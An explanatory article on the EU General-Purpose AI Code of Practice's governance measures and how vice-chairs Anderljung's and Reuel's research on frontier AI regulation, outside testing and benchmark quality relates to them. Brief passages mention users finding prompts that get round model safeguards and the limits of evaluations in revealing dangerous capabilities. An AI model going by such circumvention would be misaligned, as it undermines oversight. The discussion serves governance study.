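# Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as vice-chairs of the EU AI Code of Practice working group on governance

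## The working group, its task and its two vice-chairs

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out one way for companies to comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI models, the kind that power products such as ChatGPT. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, organised the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. One of them, Marietje Schaake, chaired Working Group 4, and two others, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were its vice-chairs. The group dealt with how the companies behind the most advanced models should organise themselves to manage risk.

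### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. A "provider" is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market.

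*Article 53* lists four duties for every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

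*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article contains almost nothing about organisation. It does not settle who inside a company should answer for a risk, how employees can raise an alarm, or when outsiders should test a model. Of the subjects that went to Working Group 4, it names only incident reporting. The drafters had to base most of the others on the words "assess and mitigate", which gave them a good deal of freedom but also left them open to the charge of going beyond the law.

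Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does, tying it to "high-impact capabilities", which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that build on the model. In a Q&A of March 2025, the European Commission summarised this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, so what the category covers changes as the technology advances.

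Because nobody can measure "high-impact capabilities" directly in a model, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that number, as the threshold above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose.

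According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), a provider may contest the presumption that the threshold creates by trying to show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission rejects the argument if the provider has not substantiated it. Because the threshold can miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train, the Commission can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It does so by weighing factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can reach. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes it out of date. The threshold still stood at 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although the Commission describes it as under review. In December 2024 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models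 in the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing models with systemic risk at "a handful", so Working Group 4 was writing for very few companies.

### Why a code

EU product-safety law usually sets a goal and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. The AI Act follows that pattern, CSIS explains in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, but no such standard existed for general-purpose models and the duties were due to apply within a year. *Article 56*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, filled the gap with codes of practice. The AI Office was to "encourage and facilitate" these codes, which had to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and be ready by 2 May 2025. They also had to include the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risk, and this requirement is the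 Act's strongest basis for a working group on governance.

The choice of a code was also political. Kai Zenner, who worked on the negotiations for a member of the European Parliament, and the consultant Cornelia Kutterer described it as a compromise in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (August 2024). By their account, France, Germany and Italy feared that early rules would hold back European start-ups, while the Parliament wanted a full legal framework. A code let the legislators agree on broad duties and postpone the argument about what those duties meant in practice, which left much of it to the people who drafted the Code.

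A provider that signs the Code may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but the Code does not give it the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The preamble to the first draft stated that adherence would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. Companies had a reason to take part in the drafting, because the Commission could have imposed its own common rules if the drafting had failed.

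### Four groups, thirteen experts

The AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024 and divided the work among four groups. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. Working Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, including model evaluations, and Working Group 3 covered technical safeguards, including cybersecurity. Working Group 4 covered providers' internal policies and procedures for managing risk, and the reporting of serious incidents. In the call, Working Group 4's title referred to all providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) changed the title to "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk", which limited the group's scope to the few companies that provide models with systemic risk.

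Academics and other independent experts could volunteer as chairs or vice-chairs. The AI Office judged them on expertise, ability to run a large consultation, and independence. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to declare any interest connected with the Code. The work was unpaid. The Commission named its choices on 30 September 2024, the day of the opening plenary. Its announcement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024), also lists geographical diversity and gender balance as criteria. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the group leaders, as Digital Watch reported in *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Most of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked outside the EU, including all three in Working Group 4, although those three each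 came from a member state.

The call described the main task of chairs and vice-chairs as synthesising what participants submitted, moderating discussions and keeping the drafting on course. The role was larger than this suggests, because the appointees also wrote all three drafts and the final text, making them the "de facto pen holders" Zenner and Kutterer had predicted. Unlike the working groups that write European standards, they did not need consensus. They could adopt rules that some or even most participants opposed, and they sometimes did.

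They had power only over the text. The AI Office chose the participants, set the timetable, gave the drafters legal advice and published each version. It kept the template for the training-data summary for itself, although Article 56 lists the summary among the subjects for a code. In a box it inserted in the second draft, it pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that some of the drafters' material on the subject might belong in its own guidelines. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, were to decide whether the finished Code was adequate. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since moved that assessment to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The companies could decline to sign. A measure that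 the Commission would reject or that every provider would refuse was of little use, and the final text took account of what each side would not accept.

### From first draft to final text

Each round of drafting followed roughly the same steps. The chairs and vice-chairs published a draft, the working groups met online to discuss it, participants sent written comments, usually within about two weeks, and the drafters revised the text.

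| Date | Step | Form of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary; the Commission names the chairs and vice-chairs | None yet |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 36 pages, with many open questions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 66 pages, with commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk |
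| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security |

The schedule was tight. The consultation that informed the first draft closed on 18 September 2024, twelve days before the opening plenary, and the draft followed about six weeks after the plenary. In the drafting plan at the front, the drafters acknowledged that they had had too little time to work out detailed proposals. The final text still came more than two months after the legal deadline.

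The official figures for participation differ by date. On 30 September 2024 the AI Office reported nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening plenary and almost 430 submissions to the consultation. In March 2025 the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave the number of stakeholders as around 1,000. On the day the Code was published in July 2025, the AI Office thanked more than 1,400 stakeholders and counted 18 working group meetings and plenaries and over 1,600 written responses. The picture-industry association CEPIC posted that message as *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A Q&A that the European Commission last updated in July 2026 also lists 40 workshops.

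These large numbers measure access to the process, not influence over it. Only a few participants could speak at any plenary. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced the first for 23 October 2024. This privilege drew criticism, but it has some basis in Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academia "may support the process". Providers were also the only ones who could sign the code. The chairs could also meet anyone else who asked, and in March 2025 they planned extra workshops for civil society organisations and for companies that build on the models.

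### The chair and the vice-chairs

Marietje Schaake, the Dutch chair of Working Group 4, was the politician among the three. She served in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, working on trade, foreign affairs and technology policy. When appointed, she was a fellow at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and its Institute for Human-Centered AI, a columnist for the *Financial Times*, and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

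Markus Anderljung, a policy researcher from Sweden, was Director of Policy and Research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) while he was vice-chair, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Markus Anderljung*. GovAI is a think tank that studies how governments and companies can manage the arrival of advanced AI. Anderljung had earlier been its deputy director and a senior consultant at EY Sweden, and had advised on Britain's approach to regulating AI while on secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. He also belonged to an OECD expert group on AI futures and was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His research covers the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), responsible conduct by the companies that develop it, and the governance of computing power.

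Anka Reuel, from Germany, was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, where she worked in the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research lab and, under Mykel Kochenderfer, in the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory. She was also a fellow at the Belfer Center of the Harvard Kennedy School. Her field is technical AI governance, the technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI, such as methods for testing models or verifying companies' claims about them. Her training was in computer science and Anderljung's was in policy, but she had already worked with members of his institution, GovAI, on the design of ethics boards for AI companies, according to the Carnegie Council's profile, *Anka Reuel*.

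### Who wrote what

Both had published on questions that the Code's governance measures address, but the documents do not show which of the chairs and vice-chairs wrote those measures. All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs signed the first draft, and the same thirteen names appear under the third, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text names its drafters by chapter, but the Safety and Security Chapter, which contains the governance measures, lists all nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4.

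The division of labour is clear only for copyright. Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the two law professors in Working Group 1, drafted those rules, and the dense legal prose sets that chapter apart from the others. For governance, the best clue is the layout of the first draft, which put Measures 15 to 22 under a heading that matches the title of Working Group 4. That group is therefore their likely source, though the opening statement describes the four groups as "working in close collaboration". The layout also does not show which of the three members wrote a given line. Later versions are harder to attribute even to a group, because the second draft merged the material on systemic risk into a single section.

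The chairs and vice-chairs cannot freely explain where a measure came from, because each signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office approves in writing. A measure can also resemble a paper for several reasons. The opening statement of the first draft credits the research literature on AI governance, international approaches and earlier EU codes as well as the drafters' own expertise, and hundreds of participants were also sending in proposals. An idea that Anderljung or Reuel had published could have reached the Code through a colleague who had read it, or through a company that already followed the practice.

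## Rules for the company: responsibility, self-assessment and reporting

More than a year before he became vice-chair, Anderljung helped make the case for regulating the most advanced AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The paper has 24 authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Anderljung was a main contributor and one of its two corresponding authors, so the paper is a fair guide to the ideas he was working with, though not a statement of his personal views.

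The argument starts from three problems:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computing power, but particular skills can appear quite suddenly. Users also find new ones after release, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine.
- **Deployment safety.** People keep finding prompts that get round a released model's safeguards, and the same skill can serve an advertiser or a propagandist.
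- **Proliferation.** In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week users had posted them on several websites.

A regulator who watches only how hospitals or power stations use AI will often act too late. The rules have to cover the developer during development, at launch and after release.

The paper proposes three building blocks for regulation. Experts, companies and civil society should develop safety standards together. Regulators need to see what happens inside companies, through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. There must also be ways to make companies comply, ranging from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest activities only, licences. The paper considers self-regulation insufficient but warns that premature rules could lock in poor practices, burden safety research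 and entrench the largest firms.

The proposed safety standards are more concrete. Under them, developers should test for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they can control the model, and let outside experts scrutinise the model. The results should determine which of four levels of restriction applies, from no extra restrictions to no release. After release, the developer should repeat a light version of the assessment, perhaps every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly. The final text of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, similarly combines a full assessment before release with "lighter-touch" evaluations at points the company chooses and justifies in advance.

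### Aims or exact steps

A regulator who accepts all this still has to decide how specific to make the requirements. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, to rules that prescribe a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce and make clear to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable, but they create uncertainty and are more expensive to enforce.

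The chapter recommends deciding separately how specific each requirement should be. An exact rule makes sense where people understand the risk well and know what behaviour reduces it, and where companies' interests diverge from the public's. Who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, and whose incentives fit the purpose. The chapter applies this approach to nine safety practices that the British government had listed in 2023, and the recommended level of detail varies. A duty to have a policy for handling increasingly capable models should stay "rather abstract", because experts disagree about which safeguards suffice for which capabilities. Duties to report information should be "quite specific", because regulators know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it.

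Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. They say this depends on several assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge those practices better than they can design them. A reader who rejects these assumptions should prefer more rules from the start.

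The Code's governance measures follow much the same pattern. They give a company considerable freedom in how it organises itself but specify exactly what it must report and when. This similarity does not show that the chapter influenced the Code, since a drafter who had never read the chapter could have divided the rules the same way by asking what the AI Office would be able to check.

### What became of the first draft's measures

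In the final text, a commitment sets out a duty, and its measures describe how a signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) fulfils it. Five of the eight governance measures in the first draft concern the company's internal arrangements and its reports to the authorities.

| First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 15, systemic risk ownership | Commitment 8 | Four roles replace short duties for executives and the board |
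| Measure 16, adherence and adequacy assessment | Measure 1.3 | Both terms gain a definition, and some events now trigger an early assessment |
| Measure 18, serious incident reporting | Commitment 9 | Fixed deadlines and a list of contents |
| Measure 19, whistleblowing protections | Examples within Measure 8.3 | No longer a duty of its own |
| Measure 20, notifications | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 | Fixed deadlines, with the report on a model due by its release |

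Much of the added detail was planned. In the first draft, which the European Commission published, the drafters said they would settle details last so that these reflected the latest developments. The second draft supplied many of them, along with performance indicators that the final text omits. Little has been said publicly about the reasons for individual changes. In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned feedback from several sides, difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which of these shaped which measure.

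### Who answers for a risk

Measure 15 of the first draft was brief. It told signatories to give responsibility and resources for systemic risk to someone at executive level and to someone on the board, for example through a risk committee. The drafters asked whether the duty should vary with a company's size and whether it needed more examples. Measure 8.1 of the final text does both, and it distinguishes four roles:

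- **Oversight** means supervising the company's whole process for assessing and limiting systemic risk.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners with that work and checking how they do it.
- **Assurance** means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, a judgement on whether the process is adequate.

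A signatory must define these responsibilities and distribute them to suit its structure, but it may choose how. The measure describes one arrangement in detail and presumes that a company that adopts it has complied. In this arrangement, a board committee or an independent council provides oversight. The executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates and delegate parts of this responsibility to the managers below them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, provides support and monitoring and may not also run research or products. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance. Smaller companies get a lighter version in which, for instance, a single board member can provide oversight.

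A company that wants certainty can copy the model, and one with an unusual structure can depart from it and justify its choice. This arrangement resembles the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, but it covers only that measure of the Code, not the AI Act.

The detailed route closely resembles the "three lines" model from corporate risk management, which Schuett (2022) applied to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Jonas Schuett was Anderljung's colleague at GovAI and thanked him for comments on the article. In the model, the managers who build and sell the products are the first line and manage the risks of doing so. Risk and compliance staff, the second line, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks everyone else's work and reports directly to the board. In the detailed route, ownership corresponds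 to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, assurance to the third, and oversight to the board. Both texts also refer to a "cascading responsibility structure" among managers.

Anderljung had also endorsed the model in print as one option. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists it among the ways a company could make clear who carries out its safety policy. But the model is also widely used outside GovAI. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, which Schuett cites, three quarters said their organisation followed it. Someone with no connection to GovAI who knew how banks manage risk could therefore have proposed it for the Code.

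The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, only some evidence that internal audit helps. Critics say that the second line tends to be too close to the business and to lack the expertise to challenge it, and that several layers of control create a false sense of security. Measure 8.1 addresses the closeness by separating the monitoring executive from the business. Measure 8.2 partly addresses the lack of expertise by requiring that the people responsible receive adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Schuett makes the modest and plausible argument that the model can reveal risks that no one is managing because each team assumes another is.

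### Judging one's own framework

These roles are part of the Safety and Security Framework that a signatory writes under Commitment 1. In it, the signatory describes how it assesses systemic risks, limits them and decides whether they are acceptable. The company must then check periodically whether the Framework is adequate and whether its staff follow it.

The first draft already called these two questions "adequacy" and "adherence" and asked for a yearly assessment, but it did not define adequacy. Measure 1.3 now defines it as whether the processes in the Framework suit the risks of the company's models, both as the company uses them now and as it expects to use them over the next 12 months. For adherence, the company must list its departures from the Framework, explain them and plan a remedy where it may lapse again. Once a model is on the market, the company must carry out an assessment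 at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident, a near miss or anything else gives it reason to think that the Framework, or its adherence to it, has been seriously weakened. It must also log what changed in every update and why. The first draft had the company present the assessment to its board, but Measure 1.3 does not include this step.

Alaga and colleagues had drawn almost the same distinction two months before the first draft appeared. Their rubric grades a company's safety policy from A to F on seven criteria in three groups. "Effectiveness" covers whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if followed, "adherence" whether the company will follow it, and "assurance" whether outsiders can verify either. The word "adherence" and its pairing with "effectiveness" are the closest match between one of Anderljung's papers and an internal measure. Even so, the distinction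 between a good plan and a plan that people carry out is obvious to any auditor.

### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 1.4 the AI Office gets the full Framework, without redactions, within five business days of the company's confirming it. For each model there is also a Model Report. It must contain:

- a description of the model, including the principles it should follow and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives it;
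- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- the safeguards and their limits, and an outline of how the company means to develop the model over the next six months;
- any available reports by external evaluators, and anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

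The condition about failure is the most useful of these to a supervisor, because the company commits in advance to what would count as evidence against its own judgement. If such a condition occurs, the company must update the report. Even if none occurs, it must send a new version every six months for its most capable models, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

The final text is more lenient on timing. The first draft required companies to send these reports before making the decisions the reports covered. Under Measure 7.7, a company need only give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, and a company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore not see the complete case for a model's safety until the public is already using it.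 The first draft also required companies to warn the AI Office whenever they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. Neither Measure 1.4 nor Measure 7.7 contains this duty.

### When something goes wrong

The duty to report serious incidents comes directly from Article 55 of the AI Act. The first draft of the Code required processes for reporting serious incidents and near misses but set no deadlines, and the drafters were still asking what counted as a serious incident. Commitment 9 of the final Code sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Near misses no longer need their own report, though data on them may belong in the report on a related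 incident.

Suppose attackers use a signatory's model to break into a hospital group's network in February 2027, and the company learns on 1 March that its model was involved.

1. **By 6 March** it sends the AI Office, and national authorities where applicable, an initial report. This covers the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its part in them, what the company is doing, and what it recommends the authorities do.
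2. **By 3 April and again by 1 May** it sends intermediate reports, because the breach remains unresolved and updates are due at least every four weeks.
3. **By 9 July** it sends the final report, if it resolves the incident on 10 May, since the limit is 60 days after resolution. This adds an analysis of the root cause, including which safeguards failed, and any related patterns from monitoring.

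The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the attack happens. A company that did not look for incidents would therefore rarely miss a deadline, so the commitment also requires signatories to follow sources such as police reports, news and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report a problem. Another reason to keep records early, according to the recitals, is that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone recognises an incident. The recitals also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If the breach had also disrupted critical infrastructure, the first deadline would have been 3 March.

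### Whistleblowing

Protection for whistleblowers, by contrast, became weaker. The first draft had a separate measure under which signatories would set up whistleblowing channels, protect those who used them, and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints once one existed. The third draft still had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who took information about systemic risk to the authorities. In the final text, Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture". Informing workers each year of the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them appear only in a list of examples of such a culture.

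The drafters gave no explicit reason for the change. The recitals note that the measure leaves the EU's whistleblower directive untouched, which suggests that the drafters saw whistleblower protection as a matter for legislation. In their closing statement, they described it as a gap in the law and asked for a dedicated channel at the AI Office. Retaliation may still be illegal where the directive applies, but a signatory with no whistleblower policy can argue that it promotes a healthy culture by other means. The change is also evidence that the Code did not simply adopt GovAI's papers, since Anderljung and colleagues and Alaga and colleagues had both recommended whistleblower protections.

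### How companies' own frameworks measure up

Many of the companies concerned already had safety policies when the Code appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025. It cautions that many of the policies' measures are voluntary, and cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

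The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company receives between 0 and 100% on every criterion, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

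| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% (Cohere) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had on each criterion. The gap between that figure and the median is widest for governance, the area nearest to Commitment 8. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These are the support and monitoring role and the assurance role in Measure 8.1. The companies could borrow both from other industries without any scientific advance, so the immaturity of AI safety research does little to excuse not having them.

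The study is best read as a measure of how much more the Code calls for than companies had publicly volunteered, and its scores do not show that any company has broken the Code. Stelling and colleagues read only the published frameworks, so a company could score lower or higher than its actual practices deserve, depending on what it had written down. They checked whether each commitment existed but did not judge its quality. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding and only partly matches the Code. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, one of the companies in the sample.

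### Who decides what is acceptable

Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. This matters because, under Measure 4.1, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then judges its own model by them. The main objection to this arrangement is that a company under commercial pressure may set the criteria to fit the model it wants to sell.

Anderljung's own work gives the objection some support. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold, like the one in the AI Act, only identifies models that deserve a closer look. A capability threshold is something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than one failure that would prevent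 safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. The paper concludes that regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues give much of the reply in the same paper. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to apply a figure like the one in aviation, so they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and to use risk thresholds to help set them. Similarly, under the Code a signatory must normally define measurable risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached, and may add risk estimates. It must leave a safety margin for error, explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable, and hold back or withdraw a model that fails them. The AI Office sees the criteria and the reasoning in full.

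This makes a company's choice visible and open to challenge, which is more than most published frameworks did, but the company still makes the choice rather than a public body. The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a lax standard with a well-written justification will stand unless the AI Office has the expertise and the will to contest it.

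## Testing and scrutiny by outsiders

To contest a company's judgement, the AI Office needs evidence that the company did not produce. Outside testers can supply it, and both vice-chairs had written about such testing before the drafting began. Anderljung had written mostly about what makes outside testers effective and independent, while Reuel had examined how much the available tests can show.

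### What outsiders need

In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), Anderljung, Smith and colleagues treat AI governance as partly a problem of information. Developers know most about their models, but they have reasons to withhold what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, and reasons not to look too closely for problems. Outsiders can check developers' claims and find what developers missed. But outsiders can also fail, as Enron's auditors did when they overlooked the company's fraud, and bad scrutiny may leave everyone falsely reassured.

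The paper sets out six requirements for scrutiny that works, with the acronym ASPIRE:

- **Access.** Testers need to try the model without its safeguards, train it further and learn about its training data. Because wide access makes leaks likelier, the paper favours controlled access through cloud interfaces.
- **Searching attitude.** Fixed tests go out of date and invite cheating. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Testers should therefore behave more like scientists than auditors and try to break the model.
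- **Proportionality.** More capable, more novel and more widely used models deserve closer scrutiny.
- **Independence.** The developer has to give up some control over who does the testing and for what pay, what they examine, how much access they get and who hears the results.
- **Resources.** Testers need money, computing power and above all time. The paper recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, the time that OpenAI's GPT-4 spent in evaluation.
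- **Expertise.** No single team has all of it, and on biological weapons only a few government bodies may have enough.

Anderljung and his co-authors also want safe harbours, meaning legal protection for people who test a model in good faith. They concede that outsiders are unlikely to find every important risk, and that findings matter only if they change somebody's decision.

### What the tests can show

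*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists problems that researchers in Reuel's field, technical AI governance, do not yet know how to solve. Work in the field can identify where rules are needed, help policymakers choose between rules, or make rules enforceable. The paper's definition of the field excludes work that only makes a model safer.

The revised 2025 version has 33 authors, including Anderljung, Nitarshan Rajkumar and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio became chair of Working Group 3, and Rajkumar became vice-chair. Four of the Code's thirteen drafters contributed to this list of problems, although the paper states that most of its authors need not agree with all of it.

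The catalogue is a grid. One side lists capacities, the things that someone governing AI needs to be able to do, and the other lists the targets to which they apply. Three of the six capacities bear directly on outside testing:

| | Data | Computing power | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding harmful or unlawful training data | Telling AI training apart from other computing work | Making evaluations reliable | Predicting effects on society |
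| Access | Opening datasets without breaching privacy | Giving researchers enough of it | Letting outsiders study a model safely | Sharing records of real use |
| Verification | Proving which data trained a model | Checking where a chip is | Confirming a model's claimed properties | Proving that the audited model is the one in use |

The other capacities are security, turning principles into technical procedures, and monitoring the AI industry as a whole. Reuel and her co-authors leave out companies' organisational processes as a target because these are mostly not technical. Working Group 4 dealt mostly with those processes, so the paper is relevant to the Code's rules on testing but much less to its rules on management.

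Reliable evaluation is perhaps the hardest of these problems. A test that draws out a dangerous behaviour proves that the model is capable of it, but when a test finds nothing, the model may lack the ability or the tester may have worded the request badly. Testing behaviour therefore gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Testers cannot try every input, because even with the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe. Researchers can build small models with a known flaw and see whether a test finds it, but that is little help with abilities that only the most capable models have.

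Testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers may reach misleading conclusions, because they cannot see what causes a flaw. But giving them more access to the model's workings may help someone steal the model. Researchers have extracted design details of commercial models using only the numerical scores behind each output. Secure hardware might eventually let outsiders run tests without seeing the unencrypted model.

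Even after a thorough audit, users cannot be sure that they are using the model the auditor examined. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which the company runs the model on secure computers that issue a certificate of exactly what the auditor tested, and a public register stores the certificate. Users can then request a certificate with each answer, and a mismatch with the registered one means that the company has changed something. The method needs so much extra computing that it would suit only a few critical systems. The Code includes no similar check and relies on companies to update their Model Reports when a model changes materially.

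### The state of benchmarks in 2024

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assesses 24 benchmarks, a common kind of test in which researchers share a set of tasks and a scoring method to compare models. The team derived 46 criteria for a benchmark's design, code, documentation and maintenance from the literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. At least two authors reviewed each benchmark, giving it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. They considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

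The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether others can run the test and repeat its results. For 14 of them, the developers had neither run the test repeatedly on the same model nor reported statistical uncertainty, so a user could not tell a real difference between two models from noise. Seventeen lacked an easy-to-run script for replicating the original results. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, scored lowest, at 5.5. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported results on both MMLU and GPQA, which scored 11.0, without mentioning the difference in quality.

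Those scores are now out of date, and the team set up a website to assess newer benchmarks and correct old entries. The criteria are probably less dated, since little in them depends on which model is newest. However, Reuel and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in them, which is that a benchmark can score well and still measure the wrong thing. The criteria don't cover this because judging it would take specialists in each subject.

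### From Measure 17 to Appendix 3.5

The duty to involve outsiders changed more between drafts than most of the governance measures.

| | Before release | If no assessor is available | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, Measure 17 | "Sufficient" independent testing | Not addressed | Independent testing, as appropriate |
| Second draft, Commitment 16 | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to assess the risk itself | Internal assessment, with a justification | A safe harbour for testers, with publication after 60 days' notice |
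| Final text, Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Internal assessment, with the missing evidence counted as added uncertainty | Free access, no retaliation, and normally no more than 30 business days' delay to publication |

In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, the drafters were still asking when outside assessment was appropriate and who could do it in such an immature industry. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) describes the feedback they received. Providers said that there were too few established assessors for a strict mandate, that the measure might become a requirement for approval before release, and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, and some wanted stricter rules than those in the first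 draft.

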